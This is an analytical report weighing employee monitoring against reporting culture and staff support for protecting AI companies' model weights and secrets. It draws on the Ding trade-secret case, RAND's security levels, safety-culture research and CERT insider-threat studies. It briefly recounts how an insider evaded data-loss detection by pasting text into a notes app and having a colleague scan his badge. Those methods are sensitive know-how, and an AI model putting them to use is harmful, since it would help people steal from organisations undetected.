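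According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year from May 2022 and took more than a thousand files. Google logged data transfers and used automated tools to search its badge and login records for anything odd, but copying the text through Notes avoided immediate detection. While Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work.

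That month, Google noticed some newer uploads, and an investigator asked Ding about them. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work, assured the investigator that he had no plans to leave, and signed a statement that he had deleted whatever he had taken. He didn't mention the thousand earlier files. Within a week he had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. At the end of December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. Only then did it go back through his network history and discover the earlier uploads.

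Ding's case is probably the best evidence for checking an apparent mistake before believing it was one. His explanation was plausible, since people do keep samples of their work, and Google seems to have accepted it for about three weeks. No voluntary reporting scheme would have caught him. But Google's alerts also missed him for a year, and the stored logs became useful only once somebody had a reason to read them. His case is therefore stronger evidence for keeping good records than for constant alerts.

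Ding's case also differs from the engineer's because he explained himself after Google had confronted him, whereas she would be reporting a copy that nobody had noticed. A thief has little reason to draw attention to such a copy, though he might confess to a small slip to cover a bigger theft. The company should therefore still check her account, but it could do that by reading the log of what she copied, without questioning her as a suspect.

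Like Ding's case, *United States of America v. Samaneh Ghandali* (2026), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, involves Google. Three people are charged with conspiracy to steal trade secrets, twelve counts of theft or attempted theft, and obstruction.

### Warnings from OpenAI's own staff

Some of OpenAI's own employees called for tighter security for years, starting before ChatGPT's launch, according to a November 2026 Reuters report in AsiaOne. They complained to top leaders and the board that controls were too loose to keep out foreign governments. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

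One complaint was about OpenAI's "monorepo", a single repository that held most of its code. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job. The repository's size and complexity may once have offered some protection, but AI agents can now search it. Employees also worried about research documents on GitHub and Slack. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense.

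OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments, and that its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". The company said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain model weights. In August, before the device was found, the executive in charge of a new internal security effort moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

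The warnings give this argument mixed support. They show that employees sometimes want tighter security themselves. But employees raised security concerns many times, as far as the board, and by their account leaders were slow to act, which more monitoring of employees wouldn't have fixed. The complaints were mostly about who had access to what, and the obvious remedy for the monorepo is to let fewer people see it.

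### From RAND's five levels to current practice

How much protection a company needs depends on whom it wants to stop. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it would probably defeat:

- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professionals who make a moderate effort or aren't after one particular target
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders
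- Level 4: most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organizations, which are mainly state agencies
- Level 5: most of the operations to which the very best of those organizations give top priority

RAND's researchers urged companies to set up insider threat programs. Much of their other advice was about access, such as keeping model weights on a few well-monitored systems and letting fewer people access the weights.

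Others have since built on this work. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to screen staff who could access unreleased weights. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights applied a similar five-level scheme to know-how.

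The companies' documents describe access controls in some detail. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that an internal service manages access to sensitive resources, including weights, and can require several people to approve a request. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time. Two people had to authorize access to the weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are so large, this limit makes them slow to copy out.

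Anthropic also revised its policy that month so that this security standard no longer covered "sophisticated insiders", meaning roughly those with lasting access to systems that handle weights, or insiders working for a state. A company that takes security seriously had decided that it could not promise protection against the hardest insider cases. Supporters of monitoring would call this a reason to do more, though it also suggests how hard such insiders are to stop.

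By late 2026 the companies had gone further, at least in their offices and hiring. Constantin, summarizing a Financial Times report, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI, where private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Other Meta employees can't enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. It says it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

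Companies tell the public much more about locks and approvals than about what they record on employees' screens, so an outsider can't tell how closely Anthropic's monitoring resembles the government's. Google's monitoring is a little clearer because prosecutors described it in the Ding indictment, but they described the system that Ding got around.

From April to June 2026, Meta captured US employees' clicks, keystrokes and browsing to train AI agents, not to catch insiders, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the program. Meta paused it after private conversations and performance data accidentally became accessible to all staff, though the company said it had no sign that employees had improperly looked at any. A security team that collects the same kind of data would have a similar problem,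 because the data is worth stealing and someone could expose it by mistake.

### How monitoring might encourage honesty

Supporters of close monitoring argue that it could increase self-reports if staff know about it, because hiding a mistake becomes pointless. This is a good answer to critics who say that monitoring will lead honest people to hide their mistakes. Suppose an engineer mistakenly copies a folder to a place where contractors can open it. If her company keeps no record of file transfers, she can move the folder back, and if no contractor has opened it, probably no one will notice. If she knows that the company logs every transfer, she also knows that the security team could find the copy next month and that her silence would then look like concealment. Her best option is to report the mistake today, before anyone asks.

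The records can also help her by showing that she confused two similar names. Without them, the company would have only her word, and investigators in that position may rely on a person's reputation, nationality or history of complaining. A record of clicks is fairer evidence than any of those, so people who worry about false accusations should arguably want good logs.

However, the answer depends on how the company behaves. The engineer has to believe that someone will probably notice the copy, which is hard for her to judge because the government advises keeping alert rules secret. She also has to expect better treatment for coming forward than for being caught. If the punishment is the same either way and there's a fair chance that nobody will look, she still does better by keeping quiet, and more monitoring only changes the odds that she is caught.

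Monitoring also catches some types of mistakes more easily than others. Copying a folder to the wrong place leaves a trace that software can flag. But mislabeling a batch of training data looks like ordinary work, and so does setting up a test on a wrong assumption about internet access, as happened before the Anthropic incidents of 2026. Employees could still hide these mistakes, because the record shows nothing unusual, and they could still fear becoming suspects. The argument that monitoring makes hiding mistakes pointless is therefore strongest for mishandled files and weakest for the errors that a safety team most needs to hear about from the person who made them.

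### What the argument leaves unproved

Trust and voluntary reports won't stop a determined thief, but that doesn't mean monitoring will. Ding evaded Google's monitoring for a year, and at OpenAI people found the device, rather than monitoring. Two public cases can't settle the matter, because a company that stops a theft early may have good reasons not to disclose it, and successes could be much more common than they look. In that case, only the companies have most of the evidence that would support the argument for monitoring.

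The premises also don't show how many people a company should watch. They make a strong case for closely watching the few employees who can copy a model's weights, especially if a second person already has to approve what those employees do. The case for recording the screens of thousands of others is much weaker. Limiting their access might prevent more harm with fewer drawbacks. For example, if fewer people can read the company's monorepo, there are fewer people to suspect when code from it leaks.

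"Check before believing" is ambiguous too. It could mean comparing the engineer's account with the transfer log, which would take about an hour and might clear her. It could also mean opening a case, pulling her personnel file and suspending her access. The Ding case justifies the comparison, but it justifies the harsher steps only when the log and the account don't match, or when someone has already lied.

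The argument's main gap is that it doesn't address how many error reports monitoring would deter. Its supporters can reasonably say that losing a few honest admissions is better than losing a frontier model, but nobody has measured either side of that comparison at an AI company. Employees also judge the risk of speaking up by whom the company fires, not only by its monitoring policy, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same autumn that it found the device.

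## The case that suspicion makes people hide mistakes

The people who worry most about losing error reports come mainly from aviation and medicine. They argue that every safety team faces the same problem, because the person who knows most about a mistake is usually the one who made it, and she has good reasons to keep quiet. In their view, treating her as a suspect gives her one more reason not to report it.

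Four writers supply most of the argument. James Reason, a psychologist, studied what makes people willing to report. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer by training, and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, worked on when an organization should punish. Amy Edmondson of Harvard asked why people speak up in some teams and not in others. They wrote mostly about workplaces where employees who make mistakes fear embarrassment, discipline or a lawsuit. Extending their argument to insider threat programs is an inference, but a fairly natural one, because most people would rather be thought careless than be suspected of spying.

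### Reason's reporting culture

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, used the term "reporting culture" for a climate in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses. He didn't expect it to arise by itself, because reporting is extra work, people would rather forget what happened, and they doubt that managers will act. Above all, they fear getting themselves or their colleagues into trouble.

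Reason used two successful aviation schemes to identify five conditions for good reporting. The organization should protect reporters from discipline as far as it can, keep their identities confidential, and separate the department that collects reports from anyone with the power to punish. It should also make reporting easy and tell staff quickly what came of it. An insider threat hub modeled on the US government's works against the separation Reason wanted, because it puts security reports and disciplinary files in one office.

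Reason wanted a just culture rather than an amnesty. He thought that some acts, such as sabotage and reckless rule-breaking, deserve severe punishment, and that staff would find a blanket pardon unjust. Reason (2000) added that members of a just culture need a shared understanding of where the line between blameless and blameworthy acts falls. His impression from experience, not a count, was that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts were blameless. If that is roughly right, a company that treats every error as possible misconduct will be wrong about nine times in ten.

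### Who draws the line

In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, a guide for hospital executives, Marx (2001) distinguished human error, negligence, recklessness and the knowing violation of a rule. A negligent person fails to notice a risk she should have noticed, while a reckless person sees a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. Marx leaned towards making recklessness the threshold for discipline, because punishment can deter people from choosing to take a risk but does little to prevent slips.

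Marx thought that knowingly breaking a rule was a poor test of blame. In one of his invented cases, a new hospital worker draws a patient's blood early in the morning. The rules say she must label the tubes at the bedside, but the bright light annoys the patient, so she switches it off and labels them at the nurses' station. There she mistakenly puts her patient's name on somebody else's tube. The patient later has a moderately severe reaction to a transfusion. Marx asks what the worker would have told the hospital if it punished every knowing violation. She might well have said that she followed the procedure, and nobody would have learned how the mix-up happened. Fear can produce false reports as well as missing ones, so a company could receive plenty of reports and still learn the wrong lessons.

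In a later interview, PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx used three categories: human error, at-risk behavior and reckless behavior. In at-risk behavior, people take a shortcut they have persuaded themselves is fine, and the main remedy is coaching. He wanted organizations to judge the choice and ignore the result, so that a reckless surgeon who harmed nobody would face the same response as one who harmed a patient. Marx also conceded that an organization can't simply announce what counts as reckless. If a hospital calls skipping a check reckless but does nothing when surgeons skip it, the staff will conclude that skipping it is acceptable.

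Dekker thinks the search for a clear line is a mistake. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of his book on just culture, he concludes that there is no line: "There only are people who draw it." Dekker (2009), in *Just Culture: Who Gets to Draw the Line?*, found that a standard definition of negligence depended on words like "reasonable", "prudent" and "normal", which somebody has to interpret in each case, usually after things have gone wrong. European aviation law at the time barred states from prosecuting people who reported incidents, except for gross negligence, but those states' own courts decided what gross negligence was.

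Dekker therefore wants an organization to settle who decides before it argues about categories. He recommends a safety department outside the normal chain of command, so that an employee's own manager isn't necessarily the first to deal with her, and he wants people who do the same work to help judge what she did. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), he added that the judges should come from different ranks. He cited research in US hospitals in which doctors typically found the outcomes of just culture procedures fair, while nurses typically found them unfair.

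Reason also wanted a "jury" of peers, but he expected it to apply principles that everyone had agreed on beforehand. Marx relied more on written categories and on managers who enforce them consistently. For an insider threat program, Dekker's question is probably more useful. The first person to classify a suspicious copy is a security analyst, who may never have trained a model and whose job is to look for malice. A generous policy on honest mistakes won't much reassure the engineer who copied a folder to the contractors' storage area if that analyst decides whether the policy covers her.

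Dekker's broader claim, that no act is culpable in itself, is harder to accept. Linwei Ding's uploads from Google continued for a year, and they don't look much more innocent when someone else describes them. The claim is more convincing for ordinary mistakes, where an engineer's fatigue, a confusing screen and a skipped check can all help explain the same event.

### Edmondson's psychological safety

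Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined psychological safety as team members' shared belief that their team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, such as admitting an error or asking for help. Someone who admits an error may look incompetent, and the people she tells may influence her pay, promotion or next project. Members rarely discuss their belief about whether the team is safe. They form it by seeing whether others respond to a mistake with interest or rejection. In an earlier hospital study, Edmondson had found that teams differed in what members expected to happen to someone who reported a drug error.

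The executives Edmondson later questioned usually guessed that only 2 to 5 percent of the failures in their organizations were truly blameworthy. They said 70 to 90 percent were treated as blameworthy. Both figures are guesses, but the executives had some power to change how their organizations treated failures.

Edmondson is more doubtful than Marx about what written rules can do. *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* (2025) lists the belief that psychological safety is a policy as a common misconception. In a passage quoted by Patient Safety Learning, Edmondson and Kerrissey write that a group builds it "interaction by interaction". This creates a problem for an AI company. The engineer may trust her team completely and tell her manager about the folder within minutes. But the manager may have to pass the report to a security office that neither of them knows, and the team's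 good habits don't extend to that office.

### How suspicion could silence an honest person

Taken together, these accounts suggest how an honest employee comes to keep quiet.

The case begins with the record that a self-report creates. Before an engineer reports a mistake, the only trace of it may be one line in a log that nobody has read. Afterwards there is a dated admission with her name on it, which may still be on file when she makes her next mistake.

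The record then reaches people whose job is to find bad actors. Dekker describes how this affected a safety investigation after a pipeline exploded near Bellingham, Washington, in 1999 and killed three people. While the National Transportation Safety Board was trying to find the cause, federal prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry. Several employees of the pipeline's operator invoked their constitutional right against self-incrimination and refused to answer questions from the police and from the safety investigators, whose purpose hadn't changed.

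The person reporting also can't know whether an analyst will read her account as an honest slip or as a cover story for something worse. Marx, quoted by Reason, complained that airline employees faced so many immunity schemes that they needed to be lawyers to work out whether it was safe to come forward. Dekker argues that the assurance officials sometimes give, that people who have done nothing wrong have nothing to fear, only helps if everyone agrees on what "wrong" means. Secret alert rules add to the uncertainty.

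Finally, colleagues watch what happens to the first person who reports. Mike O'Leary of British Airways and Sheryl Chappell of NASA, who helped run the two schemes that Reason studied, warned that a single case of discipline following a report could "stop the flow of useful reports". Even if the engineer reports her folder on Monday and loses her access on Wednesday for an unrelated reason, her colleagues will probably connect the two, and the company may be unable to correct them without discussing her private affairs.

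The early links in this chain are facts about an organization, and it can change them by deciding what to record and who sees the records. The later links depend on what people believe, and even mistaken beliefs can keep people silent.

Silence can also hide a problem that many people share. Dekker tells of an anesthetist who reached into a drawer for a drug to reverse a patient's paralysis and took the vial beside it, which contained more of the paralyzing drug. Both vials had yellow labels and yellow caps. The patient came to no harm. When the anesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake and never spoken up about it. Dekker doesn't say that they feared punishment, so we can't conclude from this case that suspicion caused the silence. The case does show that silence can leave colleagues unwarned about a hazard, and other people could easily be confusing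 the engineer's two storage areas, which have nearly identical names, in the same way.

### A simple model of the choice

The following model is this text's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an employee has made a mistake that nobody has noticed, and she compares what she risks by reporting it with what she risks by hiding it. Let R be the expected cost to her of reporting. Let q be the chance that somebody discovers the mistake anyway, and H the cost to her if the company finds that she hid it. She reports if

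R < q × H

Monitoring raises q, which favors reporting. Suspicion raises R, which favors silence. With H fixed at 10, three companies might look like this:

| Company | q | R | Expected cost of hiding (q × H) | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little monitoring, little suspicion | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | Reports |
| More monitoring, little suspicion | 0.6 | 1 | 6 | Reports more readily |
| More monitoring, much suspicion | 0.6 | 7 | 6 | Hides the mistake |

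Between the top row and the bottom one, monitoring makes hiding a mistake 4 points worse for an employee, but suspicion makes reporting it 6 points worse. The company sees more of what its staff do but hears less from them. Watching people can encourage honesty while suspecting them discourages it, so it makes little sense to ask which effect "monitoring" in general has.

Aviation has examples of monitoring that protects crews' identities and monitoring that exposes them to prosecution. In Reason's account, British Airways scanned the flight data recorder from every flight for anything outside safe norms, but managers did not learn which crew was involved. If an event was serious, a representative of the pilots' union spoke to the crew and still kept their names from management. In New Zealand, by contrast, investigators gave prosecutors the cockpit voice recording from a 1995 crash that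 killed four people, and the surviving pilots faced manslaughter charges. According to Dekker, pilots sued to keep the police from using such recordings and lost. Knowing that police could now listen, they soon began disabling the recorders on their flights.

The model also shows how a disciplinary policy can discourage the reporting it requires. Marx reproduces one from a US airline, under which an employee who made an error of judgment and reported it within ten minutes got a disciplinary letter and five days off without pay. A second mishap meant dismissal, even if she reported it promptly. Failing to report a mishap could also lead to dismissal. For someone with one mishap on file, R was therefore at least as large as H, and since q can't be more than 1, she could never gain by reporting a second.

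Supporters of monitoring can fairly point out that enough of it would still lead the engineer to report. In the bottom row, she would do so if q rose above 0.7. But for a mislabeled batch of training data, q might be only 0.05. Hiding the mistake then has an expected cost of 0.5, so even the mild R of 1 is enough to keep her quiet. To hear about such mistakes, a company has to bring R below 0.5 or rely on motives that the model omits.

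Those motives are often strong. Many people report because their conscience tells them to, whatever the consequences. Dekker says that nurses who can list every fault in the system that led to an error still feel guilty about it. Shame often keeps people quiet, since admitting a silly mistake is unpleasant even where nobody would punish it. Loyalty may lead an engineer to speak up to protect the company, or to keep quiet to protect a colleague who approved the copy. Lowering R won't produce a report from somebody who doesn't know she made a mistake, though a log or an attentive colleague might reveal the error.

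### Whether leniency invites carelessness

An obvious objection is that people will take less care if they know they can avoid punishment by confessing. Marx takes this objection seriously and quotes support for it from the American Law Institute's commentary on its model criminal code. According to the commentary, even someone who doesn't notice a risk may look harder for risks if she knows that carelessness could be punished. This is plausible, since most people drive more attentively when they have points on their license.

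Marx replies that the question is whether this extra care is worth more than what the organization would learn from honest reports. He thinks experience in aviation and industrial safety favors learning, though he gives no figures in his guide to settle this. He also argues that employees remain accountable in a just culture because they have a duty to report their mistakes, and he calls failing to do so "the greatest evil of all". He praises an international airline's policy of not blaming staff for honest mistakes they report properly. The airline can still punish recklessness, deliberate damage and failure to report. In the model, such a policy lowers R and leaves H high.

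Reason argues that leniency only works if it has limits. Staff usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules, and seeing them get away with it damages morale and makes the disciplinary system look foolish. Punishing those few shows everyone else where the limits are. Edmondson says that psychological safety does not mean "a careless sense of permissiveness", and she and Kerrissey want it combined with high standards.

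Dekker argues that accountability means giving an account of what happened, not being punished, and people who expect blame give fewer accounts. He would ask who was hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it, an approach he calls restorative. He continues in this direction in the fourth edition of his book, *Restorative Just Culture* (Dekker, 2025), which has a chapter on the limits of "flowchart just cultures".

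In a PSNet interview, Robert Wachter pressed Dekker on doctors who keep failing to wash their hands. Dekker said he would consider punishment only after ruling out every reasonable explanation in the system, including the coloring of the soap. Wachter wondered whether this made it too easy for a doctor to refuse because he didn't like the soap. Dekker called that attitude nonsense, but he preferred to ask how medical training had produced it. His approach may be right over twenty years, but it doesn't much help a manager who must decide this week what to do about an engineer who keeps skipping the same check. Marx and Reason have the better answer here because they allow the company to act.

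Even their answer deals with carelessness better than with deceit. Reason clearly classes sabotage as unacceptable, but an organization can only apply that distinction once it knows what the person intended. A hospital can usually assume that a nurse who mislabels a tube meant no harm. An AI company that expects foreign governments to recruit its staff can't assume this as easily, and spies would also know about a policy of believing people who come forward.

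## The case for preventing harm by treating staff well

Andrew Moore and his colleagues in Carnegie Mellon's CERT program, who help organizations build insider threat programs, fear that suspicion will turn some employees hostile, whereas safety researchers mostly fear that it will keep staff quiet. Moore's group proposes positive deterrence, which means giving employees fewer reasons to do harm.

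In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) made the main case for preventing harm by treating staff well. They call restriction, monitoring and punishment "negative incentives" because these try to force employees to act in the organization's interests. They accept that such measures are necessary, but object to relying on them too heavily because this can alienate staff and so add to the threat.

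### How an employee turns against an employer

The argument starts from reciprocity. People tend to respond to good treatment with effort and loyalty, and some respond to bad treatment by misbehaving. Employees also expect things their contracts don't promise, such as promotion for good work. Earlier CERT research traced sabotage of computer systems to unmet expectations of this kind.

Suppose an engineer expects to lead a project, but the company gives it to someone else. A month later, a new security tool starts recording his screen. The company may have bought the tool for unrelated reasons, but he could easily take it as proof that his employer never trusted him. If he then deletes some files in revenge, the company will probably respond with more monitoring, which his colleagues may resent. *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* (2018) warns that misbehavior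 may recur if an organization ignores the management practices that provoked it.

### Three levers

Moore and colleagues think an employer can bring its employees' interests closer to its own in three ways.

| Lever | What it means | Proposed practices |
|---|---|---|
| Job engagement | How excited employees are by their work, and how absorbed in it | Work that suits each person's strengths; professional development |
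| Perceived organizational support | How far employees believe that their employer values them, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly | Flexible hours, help with personal problems, pay in line with the industry, constructive supervision |
| Connection with coworkers | How far employees trust their colleagues and feel close to them | Team building; job rotation |

Moore and colleagues regard support as the foundation for the other two. According to the research they cite, support depends most on whether employees think the organization is fair in how it distributes pay and praise, how it makes decisions, and how it treats people in the process. An engineer who misses a promotion may accept the result if the criteria were public and her manager explains the decision respectfully. They also recommend grievance procedures, anonymous ways to comment, and a technical career track,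 so that good engineers don't have to become managers to advance.

The approach has limits. If an employee's values no longer match the organization's and nobody can resolve the conflict, Moore and colleagues say the person should be "respectfully but expeditiously ushered out". How the employer handles the exit matters because dismissal was the most common stressor in CERT's collection of insider cases.

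An AI company would find parts of this list awkward. Job rotation and sharing information between teams may bring colleagues closer, but they also increase the number of people who know how a model works. Separate work areas and strict access rules limit that number but may keep colleagues apart. Moore and colleagues want counseling to be confidential and to involve an impartial third party, yet US government guidance suggests that insider threat programs consult mental health and substance abuse records. Employees who know this may decide not to ask for help.

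### Three incidents and 23 organizations

Moore and colleagues began with three cases of disgruntled insiders who deliberately did harm. They used public sources to rate each insider from −2 to +2 on the three levers in the early, middle and late stages of the incident. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, job engagement in two, and connection with coworkers in one. The combined ratings for each lever fell as the incidents went on.

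The researchers chose cases that involved disgruntled people, so it isn't surprising that those people felt unsupported. There was no comparison group of employees who felt just as badly treated and did nothing. The researchers said that nobody could draw general conclusions from so few cases, and they used the cases mainly to choose topics for a survey.

The researchers ran the survey in August 2016 among members of an information-sharing group for people who run insider threat programs. They received 25 responses, 23 of them usable, each from one person at a different organization. Respondents answered standard questions about how supported and fairly treated staff at their organization typically felt. They also estimated how often staff committed computer-related theft and sabotage, including wiretapping. The researchers asked security professionals because they didn't expect culprits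 to answer honestly.

Organizations with higher perceived support had less reported misbehavior, with a slope of −1.04 (95 percent confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). An organization that scored one point higher for support on a five-point scale scored about one point lower for misbehavior, though the true difference could plausibly be less than half a point or well over two. For fairness, the slope was −0.35 (−0.78 to −0.12). Fairness seemed to matter less than support, which somewhat surprised Moore and colleagues, but the two intervals overlap, so the survey doesn't clearly establish a difference.

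The data are limited. Respondents came through personal networks rather than a random sample, and only five of the 23 answered every question. The researchers used software to fill in the missing answers with plausible values. The same person estimated both morale and misbehavior at each organization, and a security officer who has just dealt with several thefts may assume that morale is bad.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that support prevents attacks. A company may tighten its rules after a theft, making staff feel less supported. Or poor management may cause both the low morale and the thefts, for instance by handling layoffs badly and forgetting to close old accounts. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown cause and effect and that their result may not hold for other organizations. They describe a better design, which would compare employees who had misbehaved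 with similar employees of the same organization who hadn't.

The survey also didn't measure how closely each organization watched its staff, a gap that matters more for the dispute about monitoring. It therefore offers some evidence that supported employees do less harm, but none that heavy monitoring makes employees feel unsupported.

### What the simulation assumed

The team also built a simulation, which Moore, in *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction*, described separately. It follows a workforce of about 1,000 people over 20 years as they move between being satisfied with their employer, dissatisfied and disgruntled. Its main assumptions are:

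- 90 percent of new hires are satisfied, but only 20 percent of the people who leave are
- each month, 10 percent of satisfied employees become dissatisfied
- each month, 10 percent of dissatisfied employees become satisfied again, except for 5 percent of the workforce who never do
- each month, 10 percent of dissatisfied employees become disgruntled
- each year, 0.2 percent of disgruntled employees attack

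Moore chose these values partly to reproduce the results of published surveys. One found that about 55 percent of US federal employees were satisfied with their organization. Another, by the polling company Gallup, classed about 18 percent of workers as "actively disengaged", a group Moore treats as disgruntled. He names no source for the 0.2 percent attack rate, although it largely determines the result.

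The simulated organization has about 150 disgruntled employees at any time. At 0.002 attacks a year per disgruntled employee, the expected number of attacks is 150 × 0.002 = 0.3 a year, or six in 20 years. Moore then supposes that better management makes employees 50 percent less likely to become dissatisfied and 50 percent more likely to recover. Under these assumptions, the number of attacks falls by half.

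As Moore says, this is unsurprising in such a simple model. Every attacker in it has to become disgruntled first, so anything that reduces disgruntlement must reduce attacks. The model also leaves out monitoring, so it can't show whether too much monitoring backfires. Moore expected real organizations to resist some of the changes, and left that resistance for later versions of the model.

In his cost estimates, Moore assumes that an attack costs $1 million and that each minor act of misbehavior costs $500 in lost productivity. He also assumes that satisfied employees commit one such act every two months and dissatisfied employees four times as many. Better management then cuts yearly costs from $6 million to $4.5 million. But at 0.3 attacks a year, attacks account for only $300,000 of the original $6 million, and halving them saves $150,000. The other 90% of the saving comes from reducing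 minor misbehavior. On these assumptions, a company would have good reason to treat its staff well even if doing so prevented no attacks.

### Later studies

CERT quickly added the idea to its official advice. *A New Best Practice* (CERT National Insider Threat Center, 2018) proposed adding positive incentives to the program's recommendations, and they are now one of the 22 practices in the manual by Gardner and colleagues, including Moore. The 2021 edition still presents the ratings of the three incidents and the survey correlation, so its endorsement isn't independent confirmation.

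*The Effect of Organizational Factors on the Mitigation of Information Security Insider* (Sohrabi Safa and Abroshan, 2025) provides a partial test with a larger sample, using questionnaires from 482 employees of several UK companies. Job satisfaction, job security and emotional commitment to the employer were associated with more favorable attitudes toward preventing insider threats. Perceived organizational support had no significant effect.

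This looks bad for Moore's argument, since he considers support the most important lever. However, the questionnaire measured job satisfaction partly with statements such as "My employer recognizes my effort", which could just as well measure support. Because the analysis included both, much of the effect of support may have been attributed to satisfaction. The study also relied on employees to report whether they abused their access, and people who do are unlikely to admit it. It is probably best read as a warning that support is hard to separate from everything else that makes a job pleasant.

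Scott, Vasquez and Pina (2025), in *Factors Influencing Support for Insider Threat Behaviours*, gave 383 people imaginary insider scenarios. Participants with low job satisfaction felt more resentment and found misconduct easier to justify, as Moore would expect. But anger rumination, the habit of dwelling on past anger, was a particularly strong predictor of willingness to misbehave, even after the researchers controlled for job satisfaction. If this holds for real conduct, two employees could respond very differently to identical treatment, and part of the risk would be beyond a manager's control.

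Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing insider attacks at organizations that adopted these practices with attacks at organizations that didn't. Such a trial would be difficult because attacks are rare. At the rate Moore assumes, 100 organizations of 1,000 people would suffer about 30 attacks a year in total. If half of the organizations adopted the practices and cut their attacks by half, researchers would be comparing about 15 attacks with seven or eight, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Researchers would need to run the trial for several years or count something more common, such as minor rule-breaking.

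### Spies without a grievance

Positive deterrence works on people who would otherwise become disgruntled, but some insiders cause harm for other reasons. Anthropic has reported that people sought jobs there under false identities. Better working conditions, such as flexible hours, won't dissuade someone who joins a company to steal from it. Linwei Ding had founded his own company while he worked at Google, and Google's chip designs would probably have been just as useful to him under a more considerate manager. A person who likes her employer can also give in when a foreign government threatens her family.

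Moore and colleagues say that positive incentives complement monitoring by leaving fewer attacks to catch, and that organizations need to find the right mix of the two. Moore describes the aim as turning a "big brother" program into a "good employer" program. They offer no formula for the mix, and say that people respond differently depending on their personality, their job and the culture they work in.

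Support might still help with coercion. An engineer under pressure from abroad is more likely to tell her employer if she expects help than if she expects to lose her job. None of these studies measured this, but it seems at least as plausible as the claim that kindness prevents revenge.

Moore's own numbers also provide a good argument for supporting staff. If 0.2 percent of disgruntled employees, or 1 in 500, attack in a year, a program that investigates people for being disgruntled will nearly always investigate someone harmless, and may make them angrier. Offering the same people a fair hearing does little damage when the suspicion is wrong. But a hearing is a poor way to stop someone who is already copying files, so a company with valuable model weights would want to control access to them even if its staff were happy.

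### Whether supported employees admit mistakes

None of these studies measured whether employees report their own mistakes. Moore and colleagues explicitly excluded unintentional threats from their research, and their survey counted theft and sabotage. A company could therefore have very little insider theft and still receive very few reports of mistakes.

Supporting staff may make them more willing to report mistakes. An engineer who has copied a folder to the wrong place has less to fear from reporting it if she believes her employer treats people fairly. She may also feel that she owes the company a warning. But if her manager has been generous to her, she may be more ashamed to disappoint him, and so less willing to report the mistake.

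Some of the recommended practices could discourage candor. Moore and colleagues favor rewards strongly linked to performance because these make employees feel competent and valued. They also suggest that a manager whose employee is struggling should focus on building on what is going well rather than on what is going wrong. Both practices may be good for morale, but somebody has to look closely at what went wrong with the folder, and the engineer has more to lose by reporting it if her bonus depends on an error-free year. Her manager could avoid this by counting a prompt report as good performance. Moore and colleagues write in their outline of good practices that employees feel much more supported by rewards that managers or peers choose to give than by recognition that everyone receives, so rewarding her this way for the report might persuade her colleagues to speak up as well.

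## Studies of whether monitoring reduces voluntary reporting

No published study seems to compare how many of their own mistakes employees admitted before and after an organization started an insider threat program. Such a study would help settle the dispute over whether monitoring encourages honesty or discourages it by making employees feel suspected. The gap isn't very surprising, because many organizations can't tell how well their programs do their main job. In an informal survey by INSA, a US intelligence and national security association, only 32 percent of the people running these programs said they could determine how effective theirs was. A US Department of Defense research plan lists employee reporting and program evaluation among five areas for research. But the plan is about malicious insiders, so the reporting it covers is presumably about other people.

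The indirect evidence rarely covers monitoring and error reporting together. Researchers who study workplace monitoring compare monitored and unmonitored employees, but they measure stress, output and misconduct. Researchers who count error reports mostly compare places or periods in which people faced different consequences for reporting, while the amount of monitoring hardly changed. An insider threat program changes both the monitoring and the possible consequences, since it records more and passes the records to people who are looking for malice. The counts of error reports are more relevant because they measure the outcome an AI company would want to know about.

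### Danish aviation before and after 2001

The most useful figures come from Denmark, which changed its treatment of aviation reports twice within four years, in opposite directions.

In the 1990s, Danish pilots sent the aviation authority reports of events that might have affected safety. The law did not keep these reports from the press or protect the pilots from prosecution. In 1997, the authority had to reveal the contents of reports under the freedom of information act. Christensen (2007), one of the authority's directors, recalled in the talk *Learning from Incidents* that airlines reproached the authority and accident investigators stopped giving it extra information. In 1998, it received half as many reports as in 1996. The change was in who might read the reports, and Christensen mentions no new penalties or closer monitoring of pilots in those years.

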